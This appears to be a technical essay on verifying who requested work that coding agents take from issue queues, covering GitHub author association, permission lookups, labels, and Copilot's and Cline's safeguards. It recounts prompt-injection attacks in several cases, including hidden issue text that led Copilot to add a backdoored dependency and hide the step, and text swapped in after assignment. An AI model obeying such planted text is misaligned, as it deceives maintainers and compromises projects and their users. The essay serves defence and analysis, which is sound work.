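# Trust in the origin of tasks given to coding agents through issue queues

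## Who can give a coding agent work, and what the platform records about them

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a written task and changes code to carry it out, usually submitting the change for review. Software projects keep such tasks in queues on sites like GitHub, GitLab and Jira, and agents now take work directly from them. In a public project, anyone who signs up for an account can add to the queue. An agent that starts on the next item has to work out who requested it and whether that person has any authority over the code. Human developers mostly did this by recognising a colleague's name.

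Platforms record a good deal of information that can help identify who a request came from, but they collect it for other purposes, and each record describes only one of the several people who may be behind the request.

### From a bug report to a pull request

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's files and their history. An issue is a numbered post in the repository, such as a bug report, feature idea or question. It has a title, a description and comments where people discuss it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, also with a title, description and comments, which a maintainer can review and merge into the main branch. Outsiders normally prepare one in a fork, a personal copy of the repository. People usually call an issue a "ticket" in the trackers that companies run internally, especially Jira.

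A stranger who finds that a program crashes on an empty configuration file needs no special standing to file an issue about it. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists opening issues among the rights of the read role, the lowest of five (read, triage, write, maintain, admin). The new issue triggers an event, and the repository may have a workflow for that event, which is a file of steps that GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, runs when the event occurs. In many projects, the workflow now starts a triage agent, which would read the stranger's report and label it as a bug.

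A maintainer then decides the crash is worth fixing and names the coding agent in a comment. Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, has a typical check for such comments in its *gemini dispatch* workflow, which starts the Gemini agent only if GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, member or collaborator. In a companion workflow, *gemini invoke*, the agent posts a checklist on the issue, with an estimate of how many files it will modify, and then stops. It continues only after a maintainer replies with an approving command. The agent then edits the code on a separate branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which a person reviews like any other.

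To do any of this, the agent needs a credential. In GitHub Actions that is usually the GITHUB_TOKEN, an access token that GitHub issues to the workflow and whose permissions the workflow file can narrow. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in such a workflow typically has the token, a shell on the machine that runs the job, and the ability to post comments that every contributor can see. In some configurations it can also start further workflows. Projects can limit this access. The token in Flutter's *gemini invoke* lets the agent read the code and write to pull requests, and Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* suggests giving an agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs. But an agent that pushes its own fixes must have write access to the code, and it has that access while it reads text from the stranger who reported the crash,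 who does not.

### Instructions and data in one stream

That arrangement exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, hoping that the agent acts on them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, trace the danger to the fact that a language model receives its operator's instructions and the third party's text as a single stream of tokens and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The crash report might contain a sentence, visible or hidden, that asks any agent reading it to publish its credentials. A human triager would find that request absurd, but to the model it is one more sentence in the context, and the model could comply with a single tool call.

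A request can also do harm without any injection. An issue might ask, in ordinary words, for a change that weakens a security check. The agent would then be doing its normal job for someone with no right to assign it. Filters that look for embedded commands would miss such a request, so the origin of a task matters even when its text contains no injection.

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub by role. Triage agents label, deduplicate and prioritise new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Others run inside the continuous-integration pipeline, which builds and tests code automatically, and have shell access and often access to secrets. Coding agents implement changes. Any account can start many of these agents, for example by opening an issue.

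Isbarov and colleagues report that in September 2026 GitHub's code search returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures don't measure how many projects are exposed, because one repository may hold several such files, some files may be dormant, and many will have a check that keeps outsiders from starting the agent. They also leave out agents that need no workflow file, including every assistant on a developer's own machine. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that thousands of public repositories use the configurations they studied, and that conclusion seems safe. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that people and programs created on GitHub from June to September 2026 and counted 95 million, or about 32,000 an hour.

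### Author, editor, trigger, endorser, operator

In the crash report example, the stranger who filed the report is its author. If a maintainer then rewrites the title and adds steps to reproduce the crash, she is an editor, and part of what the agent reads is now hers. If a second maintainer posts the comment that starts the agent, his account is the trigger. The endorser is whoever accepts the request on the project's behalf, which might be the second maintainer or someone else who approves the plan. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent up, wrote its standing instructions, pays for the model and lends it credentials.

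When a developer files an issue in her own repository and starts her own agent on it, she fills every role, so "the requester" can only mean her. Problems arise in setups that check one role and rely on that check for another.

Video.js, an open-source video player for the web, used to let any GitHub user start its AI triage by opening or editing an issue, according to mihar-22 (2026), who changed the workflow in March 2026. A stranger could therefore write the task and trigger the agent without anyone endorsing it, and each run spent the project's Anthropic credits. The new version starts automatically only for members, owners and collaborators. An outsider's issue gets a label marking it for manual review, and if a maintainer then adds a second label, `agent:triage`, the agent runs. By adding that label, the maintainer both triggers the run and endorses text someone else wrote.

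It is unclear how much a person vouches for by letting a run start. Isbarov and colleagues left workflows with per-run approval out of their tests because withholding approval blocks every attack they consider, and granting it restores the exposure. That reason applies well beyond their tests. Someone who lets a run start has agreed to the run, but she may have read the description and skipped the forty comments below it, and whoever wrote the text may edit it afterwards.

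Outsiders can also take on the operator's role. Isbarov and colleagues draw the main trust boundary between the operator's material (the system prompt, the workflow file and the vendor's built-in prompts) and everything that arrives from outside. Agents also load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md from the repository and treat them as the operator's guidance. If an agent loads such a file from an unmerged pull request, the contributor can instruct the agent as the operator would, though GitHub records the contributor only as the pull request's author.

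### The project's agent and the visitor's agent

Everything so far concerns a project's own agent reading what outsiders write. It is also common for an outsider's agent to take work from a project's issue queue, as when a developer with no ties to a library tells his coding assistant to find an open issue there and fix it.

Nakibly and Babo draw a similar contrast between READMEs and issues. Project maintainers write the README, a repository's introductory page, and visitors' agents read it, so the likely victim of a malicious README is a visitor. Anyone can write an issue, but the maintainers' own agents read it, so the likely victim of a malicious issue is the project. Neither description quite fits an outsider's agent working through another project's issues, because people outside the project may have written them, and the agent's operator is a stranger to both the project and those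 writers.

A maintainer's "help wanted" label is good evidence that the project would welcome a fix, but it doesn't give anyone permission to run commands on the visitor's laptop or read his files. Even the repository's owner has authority only over what enters the repository. Nakibly and Babo accordingly define an attack to include hidden text meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it.

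The visitor's agent can also learn less about an issue's author. GitHub has a lookup for a user's permission level in a repository, but it works only for accounts that can push there themselves. jvt.me's *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?* (2025) shows the HTTP 403 error returned when the caller lacks that access. Some tools also leave out information that is public. Many assistants fetch issues through GitHub's MCP server, a connector built on the Model Context Protocol. In June 2026, advancedresearcharray's *fix: add authorAssociation to IssueFragment* (2026) was still proposing to include the author's relation to the repository in the issue data that the server returns. Without that field, an assistant has to make a separate query to learn that relation.

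### Author association

Most workflows rely on the author's relation to the repository, which GitHub attaches to issues, pull requests, comments and reviews as an "author association". Most of its eight possible values don't indicate whether the author has permission to change code.

| Value | Meaning | What it implies about write access |
|---|---|---|
| OWNER | Owns the repository | Full control |
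| MEMBER | Belongs to the organisation that owns it | Some level of access, possibly only read |
| COLLABORATOR | Accepted as a collaborator by invitation | Whatever level the project granted, possibly only triage |
| CONTRIBUTOR | Has committed to the repository before | Nothing |
| FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR | Has not committed to this repository before | Nothing |
| FIRST_TIMER | Has not committed anywhere on GitHub before | Nothing |
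| NONE | Has no association with the repository | Nothing |
| MANNEQUIN | Placeholder for a user nobody has claimed | Nothing; no confirmed person stands behind the text |

GitHub's *Issue event types* wrongly describes the same field as "The permissions the user has in the issue's repository". GitHub's *About roles* explains that members and outside collaborators have different levels of access, and the sample request for adding a collaborator in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* grants the triage role, which doesn't allow pushing code. A check that passes COLLABORATOR and MEMBER, like Flutter's, therefore admits people who couldn't make the change themselves. A project may be happy with that, but it should be a deliberate choice, and in many workflow files it looks more like an assumption.

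GitHub computes the value, so a requester cannot enter a better one. But a requester can earn CONTRIBUTOR with one accepted commit, even a spelling correction. An outsider can get MEMBER or COLLABORATOR only if somebody inside the project grants it or the outsider takes over an account that has it.

In practice, the label more often understates a maintainer's standing than overstates it. GitHub's *Organization membership* notes that membership is private by default. In *fix(pr-review): API-fallback collaborator check + authorized_users input (#253)*, cbeaulieu-gt (2026) found that the event data GitHub sends for a pull request does not show private membership, so a private member, even one with admin rights, appears as CONTRIBUTOR. As a result, an AI review workflow had been turning away maintainers' own pull requests as external.

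NVIDIA's cuda-python project had the same problem on a larger scale. Its guard, an ordinary script with no AI, flags pull requests that touch restricted folders unless the author is trusted. rwgk (2026), in *[no-ci] Use collaborator permission API for restricted-paths-guard trust check*, compared event data with a live query for four colleagues on one day in April 2026. All four belonged to the NVIDIA organisation; one had the admin role and three had maintain. The event data listed the admin as MEMBER, one of the others as COLLABORATOR and the remaining two as CONTRIBUTOR, but the live query returned MEMBER for all four. rwgk could not find the cause and suspected caching or a race condition. Private membership would also explain the pattern if rwgk made the live query from an account that could see colleagues' memberships, but the pull request includes no test of this.

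GitHub may also mislabel first-time contributors. In the code editor Zed, the change *First-contribution autolabeler* works around a suspected GitHub bug that labels them NONE instead of FIRST_TIMER or FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR. With such data, it would be a mistake to treat NONE as more dangerous than FIRST_TIMER.

Errors that lock maintainers out don't harm security at first, but repairing them can. When a colleague complains that the bot ignores her, the quick fix is to widen the list of who may use it. YunoHost's *Add CONTRIBUTOR to the allowed author_association* did this in the program that runs the project's test jobs. The code comment there still lists only members and owners, but the line below it now admits anyone with an earlier commit. A bot in an Apache repository also accepted contributors at first, until Ovilia (2020) removed CONTRIBUTOR in *fix: contributor should not be considered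 as committer*.

### Permission level

Instead of relying on the label, a workflow can look up an account's actual permissions on GitHub. According to GitHub's page on collaborators, the lookup returns one of four base levels: admin, write, read or none. It reports the maintain role as write and the triage role as read. A second field, `role_name`, gives the exact role, including any custom one. The result covers access from every source (repository, team, organisation and enterprise) but does not show which one granted it.

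A permission lookup is much better evidence than association because it shows the requester's current access level, which is what the workflow needs to check. Only an administrator can change somebody's level, so the requester cannot alter it. However, the lookup reports access only at the moment it is made. A person who wrote an issue as a maintainer and has since left will appear to have no rights, while someone promoted last week will appear to have rights even if they wrote the text as an outsider. GitHub also warns that when a project removes a collaborator, some permission updates may take extra time to finish. The lookup also covers only the account, so it cannot show whether the usual person is using it.

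rwgk (2026), in *[no-ci] CI: stop trusting public read permission in restricted paths guard*, describes how a guard at NVIDIA could treat a stranger as a trusted colleague because it accepted the permission value "read". After the trouble with association, the April fix switched the guard to the permission lookup and trusted admin, maintain and write. The guard then flagged a legitimate pull request because an insider's access came back as "read", so the project added "read" to the trusted levels. But everyone can read a public repository, so the lookup can return "read" even for a first-time visitor.

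The May 2026 version fetches the author's current association from GitHub and accepts members and owners. For anyone else it checks the permission level and accepts triage or higher, but no longer "read". rwgk tested it with an outside account whose association was NONE and whose permission was "read", and the guard requested a review. If the guard compares the base permission level, as a sketch in the April discussion did, its entry for triage can never match, because GitHub reports that role as "read". Only `role_name` distinguishes triage from ordinary read access. The reviewer also considered an organisation member with read-only access and was satisfied with the guard accepting them. That is reasonable for a check that only decides whether a human must look at a pull request, but it would be lenient for an agent about to change code at the member's request.

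Failed lookups also need careful handling. The April version treats a 404 error as "not a collaborator" and stops on any other error, so it never acts on an unknown result. Daugherty's *chore: use repo permissions instead of org membership for maintainer override* explains that the maintainer override in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had never worked. The script asked GitHub whether the person was a member of the organisation, but GitHub always refused with a 403 because the workflow's token does not itself belong to a member. The script did not handle that error, so the whole job crashed, including checks unrelated to the override. LangChain now looks up the person's permission in the repository instead.

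### The account that sent the event

When an event starts a workflow, the data GitHub sends with it usually includes a sender, which GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* defines as the user who triggered the event. Nobody can forge the sender through the text of an issue or comment, and it is the natural place to look to identify that user.

The sender recorded for an event may not be the author of the task. If a maintainer comments on a stranger's crash report, the maintainer is the sender and wrote the comment, but the stranger wrote the description of the bug. The event data records a separate author association for each text, and GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* lists separate fields for the comment, the issue and the pull request. A workflow that reads only the comment's field can confirm that a trusted person started the run, but not who wrote the task.

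Suppose a workflow runs whenever someone edits an issue, as the old Video.js workflow did, and checks the permission of the sender, meaning the person who made the edit. If a maintainer corrects a typo in a stranger's report, the check passes and the agent starts working from the stranger's text, even though nobody meant to start it.

GitHub records a placeholder account called `ghost` as the sender when an internal process caused the event or when no user is associated with the action. GitHub tells developers in its documentation not to assume that the sender always identifies the person responsible. A rule that trusts only listed accounts rejects `ghost` by default, but a rule that refuses only listed accounts lets it through unless `ghost` is on the list.

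### Edits and deletions

The person named above a piece of text on GitHub may not have written all of it. According to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*, anyone with write access can edit other people's comments on issues and pull requests. They can also edit the opening description, which nobody can delete. GitHub marks edited text and lists who made each change and when. Many projects make such edits routinely. In the mailing-list thread *Policy discussion about editing GitHub comments and PR/issue descriptions*, developers of the mathematics software SageMath considered a policy that would let anyone with the right permissions edit descriptions, but would let only the author or, in rare cases, a conduct committee edit a comment.

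The name above a paragraph, whether an outsider's or a maintainer's, does not prove that person wrote it. The edit history usually shows who did. According to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*, anyone who can read the repository can open that history, which makes it one of the few detailed records available to a visitor's agent.

A comment's author, or anyone with write access, can delete the content of a particular revision from the comment's edit history. GitHub intends this for passwords and personal data that someone posted by accident. The history still shows who made the edit and when. An author could post one text, get a maintainer's approval, replace the text and then delete the earlier revision. The record would show that two versions existed, but not what the maintainer had approved. Title changes are recorded more reliably, since the event for a renamed issue includes both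 the old title and the new one.

Deleting a comment on GitHub leaves a timeline entry that any reader can see, but only people with write access can see who deleted the comment. If someone removed a maintainer's objection, the project's own agent could identify who did it, while a visitor's agent could detect only that a comment by that maintainer had been deleted. An agent that fetches only the current text of a thread, which is the simplest kind to build, will not detect the deletion.

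### Labels

Many projects use labels as a go-ahead for agents because outsiders cannot normally apply them. Apache's *GitHub roles* describes triage as the lowest role that can apply labels. It lets people label, close, reopen and assign issues without write access to the code, and Apache projects can give it to people who help sort the queue. Many workflows therefore treat a label as stronger proof than it is, since the person who applied it may not have permission to merge code. In a project that grants the triage role freely, quite a few people could be in that position.

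An issue's label also doesn't show who applied it. To find that out, an agent or workflow must look at the labelling event. GitHub's list of issue events records an actor and a time for each labelling. Pub.dev's *LabelEvent class*, the documentation of a client library, also lists a field for the app involved. That field matters because programs routinely apply labels. The Video.js workflow, for example, labels outsiders' issues for manual review. If a project used the same label for "a bot has sorted this" and "a maintainer accepts this", its triage agent could mark a stranger's request as accepted just by sorting it. Video.js avoids this by using two different labels.

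With those caveats, a label is decent evidence of endorsement. An outsider cannot fake one by writing text in the issue, as he can with a comment that mentions approval. GitHub's tool for running agents in workflows can also treat chosen labels as acceptance of an outsider's text and raise the text's integrity level, which ranks how far someone has vouched for it.

### Apps, bots and keys

A GitHub app has its own name and permissions, and its comments appear under a bot account. If only one program holds that account's credentials, the account's name on a comment is good evidence that the program posted it, but the claims in the comment may have come from someone else. For example, a triage agent may summarise a stranger's report and post the summary under the project's name. A second agent that trusts the first agent's comments will then read the stranger's claims as the project's own view.

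LangChain's trouble with the membership lookup shows that rules written for people may give strange results when the requester is software. An agent's token belongs to an app installation, and an app is not a member of anything. Similarly, an association of NONE on a bot's comment is weak evidence of whether the project runs that bot.

Actions taken with a key are even harder to link to a person. A deploy key is a cryptographic key that gives access to one repository, typically so that a server can fetch or push code. GitHub warns that anyone who has the private key can still use it after leaving the organisation. When somebody creates or deletes a branch, the event data records whether the push came from a user or a deploy key, but if it came from a deploy key, there may be no way to tell which person used it.

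### Commit names and signatures

Every commit carries an author's name and email address, which are the weakest of the signals here. Git, the version-control program that GitHub uses, takes both from the settings on the author's computer and does not check them. GitHub then uses the address to link the commit to an account. In the forum thread *Unrecognisable author of contributions*, a user asks why some of his commits don't show his profile. He had made them with a second address that his account did not list. His mismatch was accidental, but someone could also enter a maintainer's address on purpose, and the commit may then appear with the maintainer's picture beside it.

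A commit's author can sign it with a private key, and GitHub marks the commit as verified if the signature matches a key on the author's account. This proves that someone with the key made that exact commit. It does not prove that the signer has any authority in the repository, because outsiders can sign commits too, and it proves nothing about the issue that prompted the work. An agent that finds "requested by the lead maintainer" in a commit message should ignore the name in the message, check who signed the commit, and then look up that account's permission.

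### GitLab and Jira

GitLab gives each project member a role such as Reporter, Developer or Maintainer, so a workflow there can check the role directly instead of relying on a category like GitHub's CONTRIBUTOR. The underlying exposure is much the same on both platforms. Two of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks, both using an instruction file supplied by the contributor, worked on GitLab as well as GitHub. GitLab may record less about deletions. In a thread started by sand7000, *Remove sensitive information from gitlab issue comment*, one user replied that GitLab kept no log entry when someone deleted a comment. The reply is undated and GitLab may have changed this since, so a project that depends on such a log should test it.

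Jira leaves more to the administrator. Each project has a permission scheme that determines who may edit other people's comments, and a history tab shows changes to the ticket. Most people who file tickets are colleagues, which makes the queue feel safer than a public one, but many companies also feed customers' emails and support forms into it. A ticket's creator field records the account that filed it and can't be changed. Its reporter field names the person the ticket is supposed to come from, and anyone with the right permission can change that field. A colleague may therefore have filled in the reporter's name, so an agent can't treat it as proof of who asked for the work.

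## GitHub Copilot: a stranger writes the issue and a maintainer assigns it

GitHub offers its own coding agent as part of Copilot, its AI service for programmers. A maintainer picks Copilot from an issue's list of possible assignees and later receives a draft pull request. GitHub released the agent in public preview in May 2025 as the Copilot coding agent and now calls it the Copilot cloud agent. In a public project, anyone may have written the issue, and the maintainer may assign it without adding anything.

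When a stranger files an issue and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot, Copilot is following the maintainer's directive, according to *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, November 2025). An agent works under the permissions of the user who started it, and GitHub attributes the run to that user. The maintainer therefore both triggers and endorses the task, while the stranger only writes its text.

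It is sensible to hold the maintainer accountable, since the maintainer has authority over the code and chose to use it. But the stranger's words still make up most of what Copilot reads. GitHub therefore keeps some outsiders' text away from Copilot, tries to make the rest visible to the maintainer, and limits what Copilot can do if both measures fail.

### Who can start Copilot, and what it reads

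Only people with write access to a repository can set Copilot to work there. GitHub's *Application card*, a summary of the agent's abilities and risks, confirms that this rule still applies. The rule is stricter than a check on author association.

The rule applies to the repository that Copilot will change, which may not be the one that holds the issue. According to GitHub's instructions for assigning issues, the maintainer can choose another repository if she has write access to it, and she sees a warning if it belongs to a different organisation. An issue from someone else's project can therefore become a task in hers, and the people who can edit that issue may have no role on her team.

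When the maintainer assigns the issue, Copilot receives its title, description, existing comments and any extra instructions she types. GitHub's 2025 principles limit the comments to those from users with write access. *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent* says the agent never receives comments from anyone else. The instructions for assigning issues don't mention this limit, and GitHub's troubleshooting guide says only that Copilot won't respond to outsiders' comments, which is a weaker guarantee than not reading them. The filter probably works as GitHub first described it. A project that depends on it could check by posting a harmless comment from an outside account.

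A bigger limitation is that the filter covers only comments, not the issue's description. Copilot should not see a stranger's comment on an existing issue, but it reads the same words if he puts them in the description of a new issue and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. GitHub could hardly withhold the description, because Copilot would have nothing left to work on. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that Copilot can by default look up other issues and past pull requests in the repository, but does not explain whether the comment filter applies there.

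GitHub relies on the maintainer having seen the text that does get through. Before passing an issue to Copilot, it tries to remove invisible characters and text hidden by HTML tags. The *Application card* still lists this filter, but researchers have got hidden text past it at least twice.

### Limits on the result

Copilot can push to only one branch at a time. For a new task it creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, and when a maintainer mentions it on an existing pull request, it works on that pull request's branch. GitHub's current instructions allow it to modify pull requests that it didn't open, although Microsoft's training unit *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still says it can't. Copilot cannot push directly to the default branch or access the repository's ordinary Actions secrets, and a firewall restricts its internet connections.

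GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. GitHub originally described the rule more broadly, as a ban on that person approving the pull request. Under the narrower wording, the rule does little in repositories that require no approvals, which include many one-person projects. There, the same maintainer can assign a stranger's issue to Copilot, glance at the result and merge it.

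The other reviewer may no longer have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's review feature can give an approval that counts towards the requirement. GitHub leaves this off by default and lets administrators restrict it to certain files. GitHub did not say in the announcement whether Copilot may approve pull requests that its own coding agent wrote. If it may, a repository that requires one approval could merge a stranger's request when the only person who had handled it was the maintainer who assigned it, whose own approval GitHub does not count.

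GitHub keeps a good record of who assigned the task. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as the co-author, with a link to the session log. Since December 2025, GitHub has also added the person who assigns Copilot as an assignee on the issue. Neither record identifies the stranger whose text Copilot followed, so an investigator has to go back to the issue to find out who wrote it.

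### Two translations and a backdoor

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits tested what a stranger could achieve under these rules. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes a small web application that the firm built and an issue that it filed there in the role of an attacker. The visible text thanked the maintainers and asked for Spanish and French versions of the site. The issue also contained hidden text, in markup that GitHub's website does not display and its filter did not remove, so a maintainer looking at the page saw only an ordinary feature request.

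The hidden text imitated a conversation between Copilot and its user, in which the user asked for an additional step and Copilot agreed not to mention it. Copilot treated this as a real exchange with its user. Trail of Bits had found that the agent receives an issue's title and description in labelled sections but gets little guidance on what those sections may contain.

Copilot opened a pull request that added the translations and also changed the address from which the project downloads one of its dependencies. The package at the new address contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on the server once the maintainers deployed the new version. The address was in a lock file, a long, machine-generated list of the exact packages to install. Trail of Bits chose that file because programmers rarely review it closely. It chose translations because they gave Copilot a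 plausible reason to add a package, so a reviewer would have expected the lock file to change.

Most of GitHub's rules held in this demonstration. Someone with write access assigned the issue, Copilot worked on its own branch, and a person had to merge the result. The firewall was running too, but it let Copilot download files from GitHub's own hosting, where any account can publish. Only the filter for hidden text failed outright, but the maintainer relied on it when deciding to assign the issue. A second reviewer would have compared the code with the same misleading issue.

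Copilot now checks its own work by default. It scans new code for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, looks up new dependencies in a database of known malware and security flaws, and runs Copilot code review on its changes. These checks would catch some attacks, but I wouldn't assume they stop this one.

 The lock file still named a legitimate package, and a lookup that goes by name and version would probably find nothing wrong with it.

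GitHub's documentation says the filter removes text such as HTML comments, but doesn't list what else it removes. In April 2026, however, SecurityWeek reported on an attack called Comment and Control, in which researchers hid instructions in an HTML comment and Copilot acted on them once someone had assigned it the issue. A stricter filter would also remove notes that some projects hide in issues for good reasons.

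### Text that changed after the assignment

Two days after the agent's release, security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) reported a flaw that a better filter would not have addressed. His *Copilot or Coconspirator* explains that Copilot read an issue shortly after somebody assigned it. The issue's author could wait for the assignment, replace the text before Copilot read it, then restore the original and delete the altered revision. BoostSecurity found the same flaw independently, and its *Split-Second Side Doors* puts the delay at about three seconds. A maintainer who inspected the whole issue before assigning it would not have found the instructions, because the author had not added them yet.

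Khan used the gap to have Copilot add a workflow file to the project. Workflows on a branch inside a repository can use the repository's secrets and a token with write access, but workflows from an outsider's fork cannot. Copilot's branch is inside the repository, so GitHub treats its code as an insider's even when a stranger's text shaped it.

GitHub gives workflows started by Dependabot, its older service for updating dependencies, a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because the updates bring in code from outside. For Copilot, GitHub instead kept the full privileges and required someone with write access to approve each workflow run. Khan therefore identifies manual approval as the main barrier preventing text that misleads Copilot from exposing the project's secrets.

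The barrier stopped workflows that Copilot triggered, but an outsider could still trigger the new workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. GitHub closed that route within two days of Khan's report and fixed the timing flaw in July 2025. In December it also changed the trigger involved so that it uses only workflow files from the default branch. Khan had also reported a second problem, which he has not described publicly. It was still present when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

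Khan expected that developers would tire of approving Copilot's runs and write scripts to do it for them. In March 2026, GitHub made such scripts unnecessary by introducing a setting that lets administrators turn the approval off, so that developers find out sooner whether Copilot's code passes its tests (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Approval remains the default, and GitHub warns on the settings page that without it, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access or reach secrets. A project that turns approval off depends much more on the maintainer having read the issue properly before assigning it.

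### What an assignment endorses

Suppose a stranger reports a crash in six lines of plain text, with no links or comments, and a maintainer reads the report and immediately assigns it to Copilot. She has read everything in the issue that Copilot will read, so it is fair to treat the whole text as hers. She can clarify her intentions by typing instructions in the optional prompt field, though Copilot will still receive the stranger's description. If she wants to vouch for every word, she can write a new issue herself and assign that instead.

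Hidden text is the clearest case of an agent reading more than the maintainer approved when she assigned the issue. Khan separates instructions that most people wouldn't check from those that nobody could have checked. His timing attack belongs in the second group. But the instructions in his test were in the web address behind an ordinary-looking link, so a careful maintainer could have found them if they had been there when she looked. GitHub does not regard prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and Khan agrees that whoever assigns work to an agent must check what she is sending it.

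Bug reports often include hundreds of lines of program output, which a maintainer skims for the error message and Copilot may read in full. When she assigns the issue to Copilot, she clearly accepts that the bug needs fixing, but she is much less likely to have accepted an instruction hundreds of lines into the output.

Links in the report raise a similar problem. Copilot can open a linked issue in the same repository, and the maintainer may never have considered who wrote that issue. The firewall makes outside pages harder to reach, but it does not check who wrote the pages on the sites it allows.

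GitHub's fix for the timing flaw also doesn't help if the author edits the issue after the maintainer reads it and before she assigns it. The edit history would show the change, but she would have to check it. Copilot doesn't receive comments added to the issue after the assignment. This keeps out late additions from strangers, but also the maintainer's own corrections. If she notices a problem after assigning the issue and wants Copilot to skip part of the task, she has to comment on the pull request instead.

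An issue may also be assigned to Copilot without anyone reading it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains how a program can assign issues to Copilot and recommends this for automated workflows. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a workflow that does so with a personal access token, which lets the workflow act on behalf of the person who created the token. Such an assignment can pass the write-access check because the token's owner has write access, even if the owner has never seen the issue.

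An assignment is therefore good evidence that a maintainer wants the agent to do what the issue visibly asks, but weak evidence that she wants anything else in the text. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the maintainer endorsed two translations, but not an unfamiliar script, and certainly not hiding that script from her. If an agent finds an instruction to conceal something from the person who assigned the work, it can safely conclude that she didn't approve that instruction.

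### Automations

Since June 2026, Copilot has also been able to start without an assignment. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced automations, in which a developer writes a prompt once and sets it to run on a schedule, when an issue is opened, or when a pull request is opened or updated. In August, GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added another trigger, a comment that contains a chosen phrase.

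Anyone with write access can create an automation. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, events from users without write access do not start one by default, a restriction meant to protect against prompt injection. Write access is therefore still required by default, but it no longer implies that anyone decided to give Copilot a particular task. Suppose a support engineer with write access pastes a customer's complaint into a new issue, and a colleague's automation tells Copilot to fix every new bug. The customer wrote the task, and the engineer triggered the run, perhaps meaning only to record the complaint. The colleague comes closest to having approved the task, but he set up the automation before the complaint existed.

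The engineer may not know about the automation. Only its creator can see it in the list of automations, and GitHub stores it outside the repository's files, so colleagues don't review its prompt as they would a workflow file. They can read the prompt in the session log, but only after Copilot has started.

Comments create a similar mismatch. GitHub suggests, for example, using a comment to have Copilot investigate the error log in an issue. A commenter with write access may be directing Copilot to a log that somebody else wrote.

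Projects can also remove the restriction on who triggers a run by disabling a repository setting named in GitHub's guide to automations in the Copilot app. A person who can only read the code and file issues can then start Copilot by filing one. The exposure is limited for now because GitHub offers automations only in private and internal repositories, where the filer is usually a colleague or contractor. In June, GitHub described support for public repositories as "coming soon". If that support includes the same setting, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent in a project that removes the restriction.

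Automations also weaken the approval rule. GitHub attributes pull requests from an automation to the automation's creator, who cannot approve them. The documentation mentions no such limit for the person whose issue or comment triggered the run. If GitHub blocks only the creator, a developer could file an issue, let a colleague's automation write the code, and then approve the pull request herself. The record would show two people, although only one had looked at the task or the change.

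The automation's creator also chooses which tools Copilot can use, and this may be the most useful control that remains. If an automation can only change labels, a stranger's text can at most cause wrong labels, which someone then has to correct. An automation that can push code also needs the write-access restriction and approval of workflow runs.

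## Cline: a triage agent that any account could start

Copilot starts work only for people with write access. The Cline project, which develops an open-source coding agent for code editors and the command line, used an agent to sort its bug reports. From 21 December 2025, anyone with a GitHub account could start that agent by opening an issue. Eight weeks later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, which users downloaded about 4,000 times before the maintainers replaced it.

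A malicious issue probably led to the release, as most accounts of the incident say, but the public evidence doesn't cover every step between the two. The release also depended on a mistake that Cline made after removing the triage agent.

### From the triage workflow to the release

Cline's maintainers used Anthropic's Claude Code Action to answer and sort new issues. Before the end of December, Adnan Khan, who also reported the timing flaw in Copilot, had found that a stranger could use this workflow to reach the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists five attempts to tell the company between 1 January and 7 February 2026, including a private report through GitHub and a message to the chief executive, but he received only a ticket number in reply.

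Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously to say that they held Cline's credentials for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions, and that both still worked. Khan forwarded the email to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

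At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used an npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the package had an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Cline's own program was identical to the previous version. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, as Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, but the release stayed available for about eight hours. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later.

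StepSecurity's estimate of 4,000 downloads looks about right. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package over the preceding 30 days, an average of roughly 4,650 every eight hours. But some npm downloads come from build servers or from one person installing the package twice, so the title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* claims more than the figure supports. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

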